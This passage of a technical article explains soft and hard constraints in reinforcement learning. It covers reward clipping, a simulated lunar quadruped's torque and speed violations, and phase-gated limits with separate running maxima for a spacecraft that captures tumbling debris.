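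A trainer could instead keep the penalties and clip the total reward for each step at zero. This also keeps the agent from benefiting from violations, and it leaves the penalties at full strength whenever the total is positive. But every step with a negative total then gets the same reward. If an agent early in training gets 1 for the task and loses 3 for power, cutting the power penalty to 2 leaves its reward at zero. With μ = 1, the exponential reward would rise from 0.05 to 0.14.

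Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues did not compare these reward designs, so only the algebra supports their remedy. Their experiments instead tested the limits on a simulated four-legged robot whose arm had to reach target positions under lunar gravity. The robot exceeded its knee-torque limit 13.92% of the time without the soft limits and 0.006% of the time with them. When trained with all the limits, it broke no hard limit in 5,000 test episodes.

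That robot still exceeded its speed limit 11.58% of the time. The limit was 0.25 metres per second, episodes lasted 10 seconds, and the furthest targets were 2.5 metres away, so a robot that never exceeded the limit would need the whole episode to reach them. The maximum termination probability for this limit was 0.25, and reaching the target was apparently worth the loss of expected future reward. A trainer who uses a soft limit has to expect some violations.

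### One scale for several phases

The running maximum in CaT can make a limit almost useless when a task has several phases. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) found this in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* when they trained a simulated spacecraft to catch tumbling debris. The spacecraft has to fly up to the debris, press on it from both sides with two arms, and stop it spinning.

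While it holds the object, the spacecraft should drift at no more than 0.01 metres per second. But it approaches at about 0.1, and this excess of 0.09 sets the running maximum. If it later exceeds the limit by 0.01 while holding the object, the violation is only 0.11 of that maximum. With a maximum termination probability of 0.25, the termination probability δ is then about 0.03, so the limit is only weakly enforced in the phase it was meant for.

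The solution uses two limits, each with its own running maximum. A loose limit of 0.08 metres per second always applies, and a tight limit of 0.01 applies only during contact. The same drift now gives a δ of about 0.5. Half of that comes from doubling the tight limit's maximum termination probability to 0.5, and the rest comes from the separate scale. The tight limit must be completely off before contact, because even a small share of the approach speed would inflate its running maximum again.

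Limits on the object's own motion also apply only during contact. The object is already tumbling when the episode starts, and the spacecraft can't slow it down until it makes contact. If those limits applied from the start, δ would be high on every step whatever the agent did, which would remove most of the reward for approaching.

In 1,000 simulated trials, the full design succeeded 99.5% of the time. A version trained with one limit, which switched from loose to tight at contact but kept a single running maximum, succeeded only 23.8% of the time. It caught the object every time and usually held on, but often failed to bring the object and itself to rest precisely enough.

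This fits the explanation, though the drop is surprisingly large. In that version, an approach at 0.1 metres per second exceeds the loose limit by only 0.02, so a later violation of 0.01 should still count as half of the maximum. Faster approaches during training may have raised the maximum. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues mention no repeated training runs for this comparison, so part of the gap could be due to chance.
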